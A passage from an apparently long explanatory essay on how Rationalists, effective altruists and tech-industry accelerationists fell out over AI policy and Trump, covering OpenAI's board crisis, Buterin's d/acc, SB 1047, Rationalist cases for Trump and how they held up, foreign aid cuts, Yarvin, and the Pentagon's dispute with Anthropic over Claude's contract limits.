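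Later evidence does not support their account very well. OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, according to Good Morning America. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the board fired Altman because of a breakdown in trust between them, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024) notes that the lawyers thought that the directors had broad discretion to fire Altman but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

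OpenAI paid for this review and released only a summary, so its findings deserve some caution. The summary lists things that did not cause the firing but does not address the most important allegation, Toner's claim that Altman was dishonest with the board. But OpenAI had an interest in blaming the firing on a few zealots, so the fact that the summary does not do so is some evidence against that explanation.

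In a deposition that became public in 2025, Sutskever said that after the firing there had been talk of merging OpenAI with Anthropic, and that Anthropic was at first excited by the idea. Rocket Drew of The Information reported that the deal might have put Dario Amodei in charge of both. Accelerationists could point out that the directors had at least considered handing OpenAI to its most safety-minded rival, but this doesn't show that they fired Altman to slow AI down.

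Musk fit poorly into either camp. Lichtenberg counted him as the leader of the doomers, though Sacks was his friend and wanted OpenAI to give Musk shares. When Musk's lawsuit against the company came to trial in 2026, he presented himself as the defender of its original safety mission, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). His lawyers used testimony from Sutskever, Toner and the former chief technology officer Mira Murati to attack Altman's honesty. Altman testified that Musk had wanted to control OpenAI and profit from it.

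### Buterin's compromise

Ten days after the firing, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, published *My techno-optimism* (2023), a long essay that was partly a reply to Andreessen. Buterin agrees that technology has done enormous good and that even a ten-year delay does great harm. He shares the accelerationists' anger at drug regulators who consider the people a trial might harm but ignore the far larger number who die waiting for treatment.

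But he doubts that markets choose the right technologies by themselves. People often create a problem with one version of a technology and fix it with the next. The ozone layer is recovering because governments signed a treaty, and solar panels became cheap after decades of deliberate public support. He also thinks AI differs from other inventions because it is a new type of mind that might overtake ours. He cites a 2022 survey in which machine learning researchers gave, on average, a 5 to 10 percent chance that AI would kill everyone.

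Buterin's alternative is defensive acceleration, or d/acc, which aims to speed up technologies that help people protect themselves and is wary of those that help attackers. Better air filters and faster vaccines make a pandemic less deadly without lockdowns. Secure software reduces the need for police to hunt down hackers. Buterin also argues that Switzerland's mountains helped it stay free and decentralised by making it hard to invade, and he wants technology to give everyone similar protection. He acknowledges that effective altruists already had a similar idea, which they call differential technology development.

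The essay criticises both camps. He calls OpenAI's structure an "abject failure" because a handful of directors made a major decision in secret and would not explain it. He distrusts safety plans that give a small group great power and hope it behaves well. In nine polls he ran on social media, most respondents preferred delaying advanced AI by ten years to letting any single company, government or international body monopolise it. But he also thinks the accelerationists' enthusiasm for weapons requires too much faith that America will always be in the right. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, but he fears that a dictator with an army of robots would not need their consent.

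Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, admired how Buterin's essay combined ideas that people usually treat as opposed. Mowshowitz called the essay a promising path forward and noted that it was popular with a wide range of readers. Its acknowledgements are good evidence that the camps were still talking, since Buterin thanks both Sriram Krishnan, then a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and Nate Soares, who ran Yudkowsky's institute, for comments on the draft.

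Defensive acceleration is weakest on the question that divided the camps. LessWrong readers pointed out that smog and the ozone hole had existed for years before anyone fixed them, whereas people might not get a second attempt with a superhuman AI. *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc*, a 2025 LessWrong post, doubted that small groups could build the technology Buterin wanted. For example, a family can own a solar panel, but only a very large organisation can make one. Buterin admits that better defences don't settle what to do about superintelligence. He tentatively suggests that humans merge with it, starting with brain implants, but hardly anyone on either side adopted this as a programme.

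### California's SB 1047

The quarrel reached California's legislature in February 2024, when Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047. The bill covered AI models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 operations to train, a threshold no model then on sale had reached. Developers of such models would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down, and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as an attack that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. The attorney general could have sued developers who did not comply.

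The political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the 2023 statement on extinction, was one of the bill's sponsors. Mowshowitz analysed successive drafts at length and supported the bill. Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator, Meta, Google and OpenAI campaigned against it. Their best argument concerned open models, which anyone can download and modify. A company that gives a model away cannot shut down other people's copies or know what they will do with them, so opponents feared the law would stop companies from releasing such models. Wiener narrowed the shutdown rule to copies under the developer's control, but most opponents did not change their minds.

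Anthropic asked for changes to the bill in July. After Wiener accepted many of them, Amodei told Governor Gavin Newsom in August that the benefits probably outweighed the costs, though he wasn't certain. Musk endorsed the bill a few days later. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He said he did so because it regulated models by their size and cost, when a small model in a sensitive setting could be more dangerous than a large one used for something trivial.

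The dispute over SB 1047 did not divide along party lines. A Democrat wrote the bill, Democrats passed it, and a Democratic governor vetoed it after Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, had opposed it publicly. Musk supported it, though he was by then campaigning for Trump. Rationalists who cared only about SB 1047 would have had no obvious party to vote for that autumn, but they would have known that Andreessen Horowitz was their most determined opponent.

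### Sacks, the political funds and Thiel

After his victory, Trump made Sacks the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published a talk he had given at a conference at Lighthaven, the Rationalists' campus in Berkeley. In it he described himself as an optimist about technology who was also deeply afraid of what AI was becoming. Sacks replied on X on 14 October that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and blamed the company for a "frenzy" of state laws that hurt startups.

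Regulatory capture means that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Sacks was repeating Andreessen's theory of the Bootleggers, with Anthropic as the chief one. The theory is reasonable in general, since a company with thousands of employees can absorb the cost of paperwork more easily than a company with ten. It fits Anthropic less well, because the company had just supported SB 53, a milder successor to SB 1047 that Newsom signed in September 2025, and the law's strictest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Amodei made this point in a public statement a week after Sacks's attack. OpenAI, Google and Meta would also have benefited from rules that kept out small competitors, but all three had opposed SB 1047. Clark and Amodei were also worried about AI before Anthropic had a product to protect.

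Both sides were also raising money. Leading the Future, a group of political committees that favours light national rules over separate state laws, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its main backers were Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway, an investor who has long supported Democrats, also contributed. That November the group chose its first target, Alex Bores, a Democratic state legislator in New York who had sponsored an AI safety bill and was running for Congress.

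Public First formed the same month to support candidates who want stronger safeguards. Two former members of Congress, the Republican Chris Stewart and the Democrat Brad Carson, founded it and hoped to raise $50 million, about half of what their opponents already had. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026. Both funds planned to support candidates from both parties, so the split over AI still did not match the one between left and right.

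Thiel objected on religious grounds. In September and October 2025 he gave four private lectures in San Francisco about the Antichrist, the deceiver who, in Christian tradition, rules the world before the end of time. Newspapers later obtained recordings. Thiel argued that people had become too afraid of science for such a ruler to win power by promising scientific marvels. The Antichrist would instead talk constantly about catastrophe and offer "peace and safety" in exchange for control over everything dangerous. In the twenty-first century, Thiel said, the Antichrist would be "a luddite who wants to stop all science", someone like the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg or Eliezer Yudkowsky.

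Thiel, who had begun funding Yudkowsky's research twenty years earlier, was telling audiences that Yudkowsky's ideas could bring about a global tyranny. He was not accusing Yudkowsky of literally being the Antichrist, and he also thinks that runaway technology could destroy the world. But he worries that fear of extinction will persuade people to accept a world government, a more theological form of the worry that led bayeslord to help start e/acc. Yudkowsky's proposals give this worry some basis. On 16 September, the day after Thiel's first lecture, Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which asks governments to ban superhuman AI by treaty and to monitor the world's most powerful computer chips. But governments already inspect one another's nuclear facilities without having merged into a single state.

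### Did they stay on friendly terms?

One reason the two groups had been friendly was that their disagreement had no practical consequences until late 2022. According to The New Atlantis, technology entrepreneurs had treated AI safety much as a rich financier treats the arts, giving it money and goodwill because it made their industry seem thoughtful, without engaging seriously with its conclusions. That changed with ChatGPT. Once legislators began listening to people who wanted to restrict AI, those people could affect the value of an investor's portfolio.

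Another reason was that the two sides agreed about so much else. Mowshowitz called pro-technology libertarians the natural allies of people like him on most questions outside AI. He said he had tried to "make a trade offer", apparently to cooperate on those questions while continuing to argue about AI. He wrote in December 2023 that the response was a declaration of "ad hominem internet war".

The Rationalists kept to their rules of conduct even in this dispute. When Forbes used voice-matching software to reveal that Beff Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, Mowshowitz condemned the magazine before criticizing Verdon's ideas. He wrote that nobody should expose a pseudonymous writer, even one whose policies might kill everyone you love. He had seen no one defend Forbes, and Alexander, who had been through something similar with The New York Times, objected most strongly. Mike Solana, a writer who works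 for Thiel's venture capital firm, was among the angriest on the other side. For a few days, Rationalists and accelerationists both defended Verdon against Forbes.

Verdon refused to debate Patel, whom he accused of promoting worthless cryptocurrencies, and withdrew from a debate with Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety. He did agree to debate Connor Leahy, another prominent critic. On his podcast, Lonsdale introduced e/acc as the "antidote" to a gloomy culture and Verdon, its founder, as an opponent of doomers who "sow distrust of technology".

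Friendly relations lasted best among people with little money or power at stake. Elmore and Chau debated each other at Manifest, and Krishnan and Soares both helped improve Buterin's draft. Relations with the leading investors were much worse. Andreessen had been calling AI safety a cult since June 2023, more than two and a half years before the Pentagon punished Anthropic. This is a serious problem for Read's idea of an alliance, if the alliance is supposed to have included Andreessen. Many Rationalists still saw the accelerationists as potential friends who were wrong about one issue, but Andreessen and Sacks treated that disagreement as a reason to defeat the Rationalists.

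## Why did some Rationalists back Trump in 2024, and how did their reasons hold up?

Musk endorsed Trump in July 2024, on the day a gunman wounded Trump at a rally in Pennsylvania. Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz endorsed him days later, just after he picked JD Vance, a former venture capitalist, as his running mate. According to The New York Review of Books, Thiel gave $15 million to Vance's 2022 Senate campaign and Sacks gave $1 million, and both joined Musk in urging Trump to choose Vance. The Nation (2024) reported that Andreessen and Horowitz would donate to pro-Trump political committees.

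Their stated reasons were mostly about business, although Horowitz said "the future of America is literally at stake". City Journal's *Tech for Trump*, a sympathetic account, lists the Biden administration's hostility to crypto, its resistance to big companies buying startups, and its proposed tax on unrealised capital gains. Under such a tax, a very rich founder whose shares rose by $100 million on paper could owe millions before selling any of them. *Silicon Valley Leaders Cast Their Lot With Donald Trump* (Hendrix, 2024) discusses the endorsements with three critics of the industry. Dave Karpf, a media scholar, thought the two investors mainly wanted the government to help their portfolio or leave it alone. Henry Farrell, a political scientist, thought they also sincerely believed that entrepreneurs drive all human progress, and noticed how hurt they were that senior officials would not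 meet them.

Few Rationalists had a venture fund to protect, and the best-known arguments for Trump from people in or near the community were about institutions, economic growth and AI. *Three Months In, Evaluating Three Rationalist Cases for Trump*, posted on the EA Forum in April 2025, evaluates three of these arguments, by Richard Ngo, Richard Hanania and Samuel Hammond. One commenter there remembered "a pretty strong swing" towards Trump in Silicon Valley, tpot and the wider Rationalist community. But more than nine in ten of Alexander's readers still did not rate Trump favourably after the election, so the essays are better evidence of how a few people justified voting for him than of how many people voted for him.

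### Three arguments for Trump

Ngo, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, had the closest ties to the Rationalists. He argued on Twitter that most elite institutions had become "leftist monocultures". He believed that health officials had lied during the pandemic and that bureaucrats had threatened social media companies into removing posts. He feared that America would gradually adopt the kind of censorship he saw in England, France and Germany. He hoped that Silicon Valley would become the core of the Republican Party over the next five to ten years, and that people like Musk, Thiel, Luckey and Andreessen would bring new energy to Washington. Within the party he preferred the entrepreneur Vivek Ramaswamy, who wanted a much smaller state, to Vance, who was more willing to use tariffs and government power.

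Hanania had a much lower opinion of the people he was voting with. In "Hating Modern Conservatism While Voting Republican", he called many conservatives stupid, bigoted and hostile to democracy, and said it would be reasonable to jail Trump for attempting a coup. But he cared most about economic growth. In an election where "one side threatens democracy and the other threatens capitalism", he chose the side he thought would do less harm to capitalism. He also thought the left was better at restricting freedom when it tried, because it could count on support from educated elites.

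Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, wrote "The EA Case for Trump 2024". He considered himself a kind of rationalist but had philosophical disagreements with effective altruism. He asked readers to imagine casting the deciding vote and to disregard how repugnant their friends found Trump. Most of the essay compares policies. For example, he cited an estimate that the drug price controls in Biden's Inflation Reduction Act would prevent 135 new drugs from reaching the market by 2039, and contrasted the controls with Operation Warp Speed, the first Trump administration's vaccine programme, which by his figures saved 140,000 American lives. He also expected lower taxes on research, more skilled immigration, and help from Vance in raising the birth rate.

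His argument about AI came from a theory of the two parties by the political scientists Matt Grossmann and David Hopkins. They describe the Democrats as a coalition of social groups that each want something from government, and the Republicans as the vehicle of an ideological movement. Hammond reasoned as follows:

1. The next president might be in office when somebody builds human-level AI.
2. The dangers of such a machine are still mostly theoretical, so no large interest group is demanding protection from them.
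3. A party that answers to interest groups will therefore concentrate on something else, such as biased algorithms or threatened jobs.
4. A party that answers to ideas can adopt the best policy directly, provided that the policy fits its principles. Hammond thought Operation Warp Speed had come about in this way, since no lobby had asked for it.

"Would you entrust the future of humanity to Randi Weingarten?" he asked, referring to the head of a large teachers' union. He had served on Project 2025's AI policy committee, and he reported that the people planning Trump's return took the risks of human-level AI seriously.

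### The arguments against

Alexander answered about a week before the election with *ACX Endorses Harris, Oliver, Or Stein*. He told readers in swing states to vote for Harris, and said readers elsewhere could vote for her or a third-party candidate, such as the Libertarian Chase Oliver or the Green Jill Stein. He had given much the same advice in 2016, when Hillary Clinton was the Democratic candidate.

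Alexander worried that Trump would resemble Hugo Chávez, and did not expect him to behave like Hitler. Chávez ruled Venezuela without concentration camps and with barely any secret police, but he replaced competent officials with flatterers, so nobody could stop his bad ideas, and ambitious people left the country. Alexander thought Trump might bring America a tenth of the way to this, and that the next president would then feel entitled to break more rules, and the one after that still more. In particular, he feared that Trump would threaten opponents with prison or the loss of government contracts.

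Alexander admitted that one argument for Trump, similar to Ngo's, troubled him. According to this argument, the rioters who stormed the Capitol on 6 January 2021 never had much chance of taking over the government, while officials and social media companies had quietly suppressed opinions so skilfully that nobody could tell corporate choice from coercion. A reasonable person might therefore fear the officials and companies more than the rioters.

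Alexander's main reply was that a country has to stop mobs from attacking elected politicians before it can deal with people who gain too much influence within the rules. He compared this to how the law treats a climate protester who throws paint at a picture and an oil executive whose company may have done far more harm. The protester goes to jail and the executive does not, because the protester broke a clear law. People disagree about which harms are subtle and serious, but nearly everyone can support laws against vandalism.

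Alexander also thought Trump wanted to do most of the things that alarmed people about Democrats. Maxim Lott, who wrote a fourth essay in the genre, "The Rational Case for Trump", had objected that Harris would abolish the filibuster, which lets a minority of senators block most laws. Alexander pointed out that Trump wanted to abolish it too.

In the most personal part of the post, Alexander explains why a Rationalist might be tempted to back Trump. He compares leaving the liberal establishment to leaving a fundamentalist religion. A person who has made such a break can become so focused on his conflict with the Democratic Party that he hardly thinks about Republicans. Alexander was furious when Harris proposed price controls but felt almost nothing when Trump proposed tariffs and price controls of his own. He had to remind himself to compare the two candidates rather than judge one of them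 alone.

In August 2024 a group of effective altruist volunteers made a more practical case against Trump on the EA Forum. They argued that his attempt to overturn the 2020 election should disqualify him, and that he would face fewer restraints in a second term. Trump planned to make it easier to fire as many as 50,000 civil servants and had promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI on his first day. The volunteers estimated that donations to help Harris would do at least five times as much good as donations to the best global health charities.

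That estimate depends on the chance of changing the result. The group correctly expected fewer than 300,000 votes in the decisive states to settle the election. Trump's combined lead in Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin was about 230,000. But they thought even the best methods cost $1,000 or more per extra vote. At that price, closing the gap would have cost at least $230 million.

### Tariffs and Hanania's reversal

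The most popular reader comments on both Hanania's and Hammond's essays objected that Trump was promising a 10 percent tariff on all imports. Several commenters on Hanania's essay did not believe he would do it. One thought it was a negotiating ploy, and another said Trump would need an act of Congress. A third replied that Congress had already given presidents the power to impose tariffs. Hanania expected something like Trump's first term, when tariffs rose without doing enough damage to outweigh the other policies.

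On 2 April 2025 Trump announced tariffs of at least 10 percent on most of the world, with much higher rates for many countries. Hanania wrote on Twitter that voting for Trump had been a mistake. The next day, in *Kakistocracy as a Natural Result of Populism*, Hanania blamed populism as well as Trump's personality. He argued that movements against elites tend to produce kakistocracy, or rule by the people least fit to govern. In his account, these movements' voters know less about politics, so leaders can fail or steal without losing support. He also argued that the movements remove the gatekeepers who keep out cranks, and that the cranks outnumber the people the gatekeepers wrongly excluded.

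He cited a study by Manuel Funke and colleagues, who compared countries under populist leaders with estimates of how they would otherwise have done. After 15 years, income per person was about 10 percent lower under the populists, or roughly 0.7 percentage points of lost growth a year. That should matter a great deal to someone who votes on growth. The study came out in 2023, so Hanania could have used it before the election.

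Later that month, in *What I Got Wrong About Trump*, Hanania added the administration's treatment of science and the law to his complaints. The administration had proposed cutting the National Institutes of Health's budget by 44 percent and the National Science Foundation's by 55 percent. Trump had put the vaccine opponent Robert F. Kennedy Jr. in charge of health and a loyalist in charge of the FBI. Hanania had believed the Republican Party of 2024 was about 60 percent Trump cult and 40 percent conservative ideology. He now thought it was 80 percent cult and that nobody in the party would therefore restrain Trump.

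Hanania has been unusually frank about why he got this wrong. He had written about the Trump cult for years, but taking his own analysis seriously would have meant more or less becoming a Democrat. He had also written a book on civil rights law and expected Trump to carry out its recommendations, which Trump mostly did. Hanania compared this to finding an ally who agrees with you about how to fix a bridge's potholes, then learning that he plans to blow up the bridge.

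On election night, Hanania assured viewers of a livestream that Trump would not appoint Kennedy, and said he might admit to a mistake if it happened. Trump nominated Kennedy nine days later. Despite this first warning, Hanania did not publicly change his mind until April, almost five months after the nomination. The delay suggests that even a person who names a test in advance may be slow to accept the result.

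The EA Forum review concluded that Hanania was "basically wrong, but so were the markets". This is too generous to him. Share prices rose after the election, but traders on betting sites considered a large tariff increase quite likely, though they did not foresee anything as extreme as April's announcement. Hanania had set up a betting market on whether the average tariff would reach 6 percent in any quarter of 2025, well above the first-term peak of 3.5 percent. On election day, traders there put the chance at 35 percent, and traders on a similar market at Kalshi put it at 60 percent.

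In the LessWrong comments on *Three Months In, Evaluating Three Rationalist Cases for Trump*, one reader respected Hanania for admitting the error but said that clever people keep thinking they can control a dangerous movement. The reader said they join a movement with few experts, expect to rise quickly, and lose their influence the first time they disagree with the crowd. Another reader thought that changing one's mind was a low bar and wanted a deeper explanation of why so many forecasters had failed.

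In one respect, things turned out better than Hanania feared in April. A commenter cited a Wall Street Journal report that two cabinet members had hurried to the Oval Office on 9 April, while Trump's most protectionist adviser was in another meeting, and persuaded him to suspend some of the tariffs. Share prices recovered by the summer and the economy kept growing, but average tariffs still passed 6 percent that year. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind many of the tariffs did not authorise them, and Trump turned to other laws to replace them. Readers on both sides of the argument over whether he needed Congress were partly right, but importers had paid the tariffs for almost a year before the ruling.

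Hanania has since written a book about his reversal, *Kakistocracy: Why Populism Ends in Disaster*. Discussing it in 2026 on the Ash Center's *Terms of Engagement—Kakistocracy, Populism, and Elites in American Politics*, he said that he had once influenced the right and was horrified at what he "had helped create". Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's old blogging partner, liked the book less than Hanania's earlier ones, but in *Hanania on Populism* he accepted its main claim, that factions whose supporters are less elite tend to govern worse, other things being equal.

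### Ngo and the new elite

Ngo's coalition began to break up almost immediately. Trump had named Musk and Ramaswamy to lead the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), an office for cutting spending and staff. Ramaswamy left at once to run for governor of Ohio. Musk stayed until the end of May and publicly fell out with Trump a week later. Even before that, *The Tech Right Is Not Succeeding*, on Noahpinion, described how Musk, whom some had called a co-president, had lost much of his influence within two months.

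The review called Ngo's technology-led government "wishcasting", but his prediction was about the next five to ten years, and three months was too short to test it. Sacks and several other technologists kept their jobs in the White House, where they had real influence over AI and crypto but much less over trade and immigration. Ngo's side mostly lost on the question that divided Ramaswamy from Vance. In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas, which technology companies use to hire skilled foreigners.

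The review judged Ngo's claim that Trump would threaten the left's hold on institutions more favorably, calling it "basically sound". Trump did threaten universities, law firms and newspapers. But Ngo wanted healthier institutions, and attacking a university does not make its research more honest. The administration also asked Harvard for viewpoint diversity in every department, which Hanania complained would require a new kind of affirmative action.

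LessWrong readers also disputed Ngo's remark about censorship in Europe. One looked up several international indexes and found that they ranked European countries above the United States on free speech. Others replied that the indexes measured something else. The Reporters Without Borders index, for instance, includes concentration of media ownership. Britain can prosecute people for "grossly offensive" messages, and German law has special penalties for defaming politicians. American courts would strike down both. Ngo has the better argument on the law, but the pressure he feared from American officials continued under Trump. In September 2025 the head of the Federal Communications Commission threatened broadcasters over remarks by a comedian, and ABC took his show off the air for several days.

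In March, Ngo (2025) argued in *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking* that AI safety people, now that they had real influence, needed to understand politics much better and worry more about doing large-scale harm. He went further in another post, arguing that power and money had caused the community's norms to fail, according to *Pragmatisation the way forward*, a reply on LessWrong. Ngo has also described Anthropic as implicitly the cultural, financial and leadership centre of effective altruism. He still distrusted institutions after the election, but he was now criticising those in or near his own community. This is compatible with his case for Trump and is not a public reversal like Hanania's.

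### Hammond and AI policy

Trump repealed Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office. Hammond had argued that AI safety was not a partisan issue, citing a poll in which 69 percent of voters, including 64 percent of Republicans, supported the order. Even if the poll was accurate, it did not predict what a Republican president would do. The day after the repeal, OpenAI and two partners announced Stargate, a huge data centre project, at the White House. Two days later Trump signed his own order, mostly about keeping AI free of "ideological bias". In February 2025 Vance told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety".

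Hammond admitted by April that "we've been mostly sampling from the left tail", meaning that most events so far had been near the bad end of what he had thought possible. His official position was that it was too soon to tell.

Later events partly supported Hammond's view. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for research into how AI models work and for tests of whether they could help someone build weapons. Even Mowshowitz thought it was pretty good. The plan also made competition with China a priority, as Hammond had wanted. But in December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China, which are much more powerful than the chips it could sell there before. Two months later the administration tried to punish Anthropic, one of the companies most worried about catastrophic AI.

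The weakest step in Hammond's argument was the claim that Republicans were relatively free of interest groups. Andreessen Horowitz, whose founders were backing Trump, was an interest group with strong views on AI and a great deal of money. Officials who took human-level AI very seriously could still conclude that America should build it as fast as possible. Even if Hammond's inside information was true, it may have been little help in predicting policy.

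His other predictions had mixed results. A July 2025 law let companies deduct domestic research costs immediately, as he had hoped. He had criticised Harris for wanting to pay no more for drugs than the average price in comparable countries, but in May 2025 Trump demanded that companies match the lowest. That August, Kennedy's department cancelled nearly $500 million of projects on mRNA vaccines, the technology behind Operation Warp Speed's greatest success.

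The opponents' forecasts did better. The volunteers were right about the AI order, the weaker restraints, and the civil service plan, which Trump revived on his first day. Alexander's fear of political prosecutions also proved reasonable. In September 2025 Trump publicly urged his attorney general to act against former FBI director James Comey, and a grand jury indicted him within days, though a judge later threw out the case. Trump also demanded an end to the filibuster that autumn. But Alexander was too pessimistic about the Supreme Court, which ruled against Trump on tariffs.

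### The fight over foreign aid

For many Rationalists and effective altruists, the first big quarrel of Trump's second term was over foreign aid. On 20 January 2025 Trump ordered a 90-day pause in aid, and within days the State Department told most projects to stop work. In early February Musk boasted of feeding USAID, the main aid agency, "into the wood chipper". The administration cancelled 83 percent of USAID's programmes and closed the agency on 1 July.

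The pause also hit PEPFAR, the AIDS programme that George W. Bush founded in 2003. It pays for the treatment of about 20 million people, and the US government credits it with saving 25 million lives. Officials exempted life-saving treatment from the pause, but payments stalled and many clinics closed anyway. Critics of Hammond's essay had raised PEPFAR before the election. One thought that, by number of lives, it had arguably mattered more than the Iraq War, and complained that Hammond had not mentioned it.

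Alexander defended PEPFAR early in the year against people who said America should look after its own citizens first. He answered that money saved by cancelling one programme does not automatically go to a better one. PEPFAR costs about 0.1% of the federal budget, and nobody in Washington was planning to spend the savings on poor Americans. Poor Americans would probably never notice if the programme ended, but people who lost their HIV drugs would notice very soon.

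In May Alexander criticised Tyler Cowen, a libertarian-leaning economist whose blog, Marginal Revolution, Rationalists have read and linked to for years. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, had told senators that only 12 cents of each USAID dollar reached recipients. Cowen did not fully endorse this, but he treated the agency's reliance on outside organisations as a serious problem. Alexander objected that Rubio's figure was roughly the share that went *directly* to local groups. If the agency gives $100 to an international charity, which spends $85 on malaria drugs and their delivery and $15 on its offices, none of the money has gone directly to a local group, but most of it has reached the people it was for. Cowen replied, and Alexander wrote a second post saying he still thought Cowen was wrong.

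The quarrel with Cowen was not with the Tech Right, since he runs no fund and had criticised Trump's tariffs. But the cuts were largely Musk's work, and they destroyed the kind of programme that effective altruists admire most. One of Musk's young engineers had named the book version of Yudkowsky's Sequences as the book that influenced him most. His example alone does not show that Rationalists supported the cuts, though some of them were upset to learn of it.

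### "Moldbug Sold Out"

In his endorsement of Harris, Alexander jokingly listed Yarvin among the far-right figures who also thought Trump was the wrong choice. By May 2025 Yarvin was urging Trump to act more like a dictator. Alexander responded in *Moldbug Sold Out* (Moldbug was Yarvin's old pen name), accusing him of abandoning his own theory.

That theory, which Yarvin set out in the late 2000s, included many safeguards. He admitted that fascism and communism had been horrifying, but he blamed the struggle for power, which he thought dictatorships shared with democracies. He argued that a ruler who has to win power owes favours to supporters and fears rivals, so he becomes corrupt or violent. Yarvin proposed a state organised like a company, with shareholders choosing a board of directors that could dismiss the chief executive if he governed badly. All weapons would need a cryptographic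 code to fire, and the board would hold a master code, so a dismissed ruler could not use the army to stay in office. The world would consist of many such city-states, and people who disliked one could move to another.

Yarvin also had strict rules about how his followers should gain power. They were not to campaign, protest, found a party or even try to influence public opinion. They should make themselves worthy of power and wait for people to offer it to them. He warned that right-wingers who broke these rules would end up with right-wing populism, and gave Hitler as the example. Alexander counts sixteen conditions that Yarvin treated as essential in his old posts, and finds that the Trump administration meets none of them.

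The central disagreement is about whether the success of companies is a good argument for absolute rule. In 2025 Yarvin often argued that his laptop was made under an absolute ruler, Apple's chief executive, and that a government department would have made a much worse one. Alexander replies that companies have a government above them. If Apple's chief executive stole the shareholders' money, the courts and police would stop him, but a president with unlimited power who decided to rob the country's richest people would also be in charge of the police. Checks and balances exist to solve this problem, which companies never face. The younger Yarvin understood this, which is why he invented the board and the coded weapons.

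Alexander agrees that Yarvin had dealt with the danger of a mad dictator in theory, as Yarvin's admirers could point out, but says this is no use when Trump has adopted none of the remedies. He accuses Yarvin of making ordinary strongman politics look like a clever idea. He also considers kinder explanations. Yarvin might feel bound to support whoever is in power, since he once half-jokingly endorsed Biden, or he might be in despair about the country. Alexander invites him to explain where he changed his mind and why his old warnings no longer apply.

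The charge of selling out is a little too simple, because Yarvin was also criticising the administration. emptywheel's *Yarvin On Trump And His Henchmen* describes posts in which he called it a mistake to seize foreigners on the street and put them in vans, and complained that Trump was handling tariffs badly. But he was objecting to Trump's methods, whereas Alexander was asking why Yarvin trusted an elected populist with such power at all.

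Alexander had been arguing against neoreaction since 2013, so the essay did not end a friendship. He had treated Yarvin as an interesting opponent but now treated him as corrupted. He did write in 2025 that he had enjoyed Yarvin's old blog, found parts of it good, and hoped its readers would build something useful out of them.

### When did people start to turn away?

Alexander opposed Trump in both 2016 and 2024. Of the three people who had argued for Trump, Hanania clearly reversed himself, ten months before the Pentagon punished Anthropic. Some of his readers who had also expected a repeat of the first term wrote that the tariffs had changed their minds. These changes of opinion about Trump had nothing to do with AI.

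Some people on LessWrong wanted to act on their change of mind. In *Strong Bipartisan Leadership for Resistance to Trump*, one participant said they could be persuaded to make opposing Trump their top priority, and hoped to find a leader whom former members of his administration would support. They held back partly because they thought about half the country already knew Trump was dangerous, while far fewer people understood what was coming from AI. Another reader urged Mowshowitz to stay out of the argument and concentrate on the details of AI policy, where he could still persuade Republicans. People who gave this advice might dislike the administration intensely but rarely say so.

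The Tech Right's enthusiasm for Trump had begun to fade as well. A year into his second term, the writer Jasmine Sun told The Argument that she saw "a sense of embarrassment and a sense of retreat" among some of his supporters in technology, although others remained sincere populists.

The anger that Read noticed in February 2026 had begun earlier, but in 2025 most of it had other targets. Rationalists argued with Trump, Musk, Cowen and Yarvin about tariffs, medicine and dictatorship. Apart from Musk, they seldom focused on the leading technology investors, even after Sacks attacked Anthropic that October. A Rationalist could conclude that voting for Trump had been a disaster and still be on good terms with an investor who had voted for him.

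## What was the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic about?

The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any legal purpose, and Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that kill without a human making the decision. The company was already working for the military and wanted to continue. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute. Judge Rita Lin issued it in August 2026 to decide one of Anthropic's two lawsuits. The two sides agreed on most of the facts in the order, but another court reached very different conclusions about whether the government had acted lawfully.

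### Anthropic's work for the military

Anthropic had sought military customers. In November 2024 it announced a partnership with Palantir and Amazon to supply Claude to American intelligence and defense agencies. By March 2025 the Defense Department was using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. The department also cleared Anthropic to support top-secret projects after vetting it for 18 months. In July 2025 the department signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with Anthropic, and it made similar agreements with OpenAI, Google and xAI.

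Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its terms for the public. They let the Pentagon use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon typed into Claude, so it might never have found out about a violation. It also could not alter the model or switch it off once the Pentagon had installed it.

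### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the department's platform for AI tools. The department told Anthropic it would have to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put similar language into every AI services contract, in a memo with a section headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism".

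Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two exceptions. From December to early March, Amodei negotiated by email with Emil Michael, a former Uber executive and the department's under secretary for research and engineering. They politely exchanged draft clauses, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

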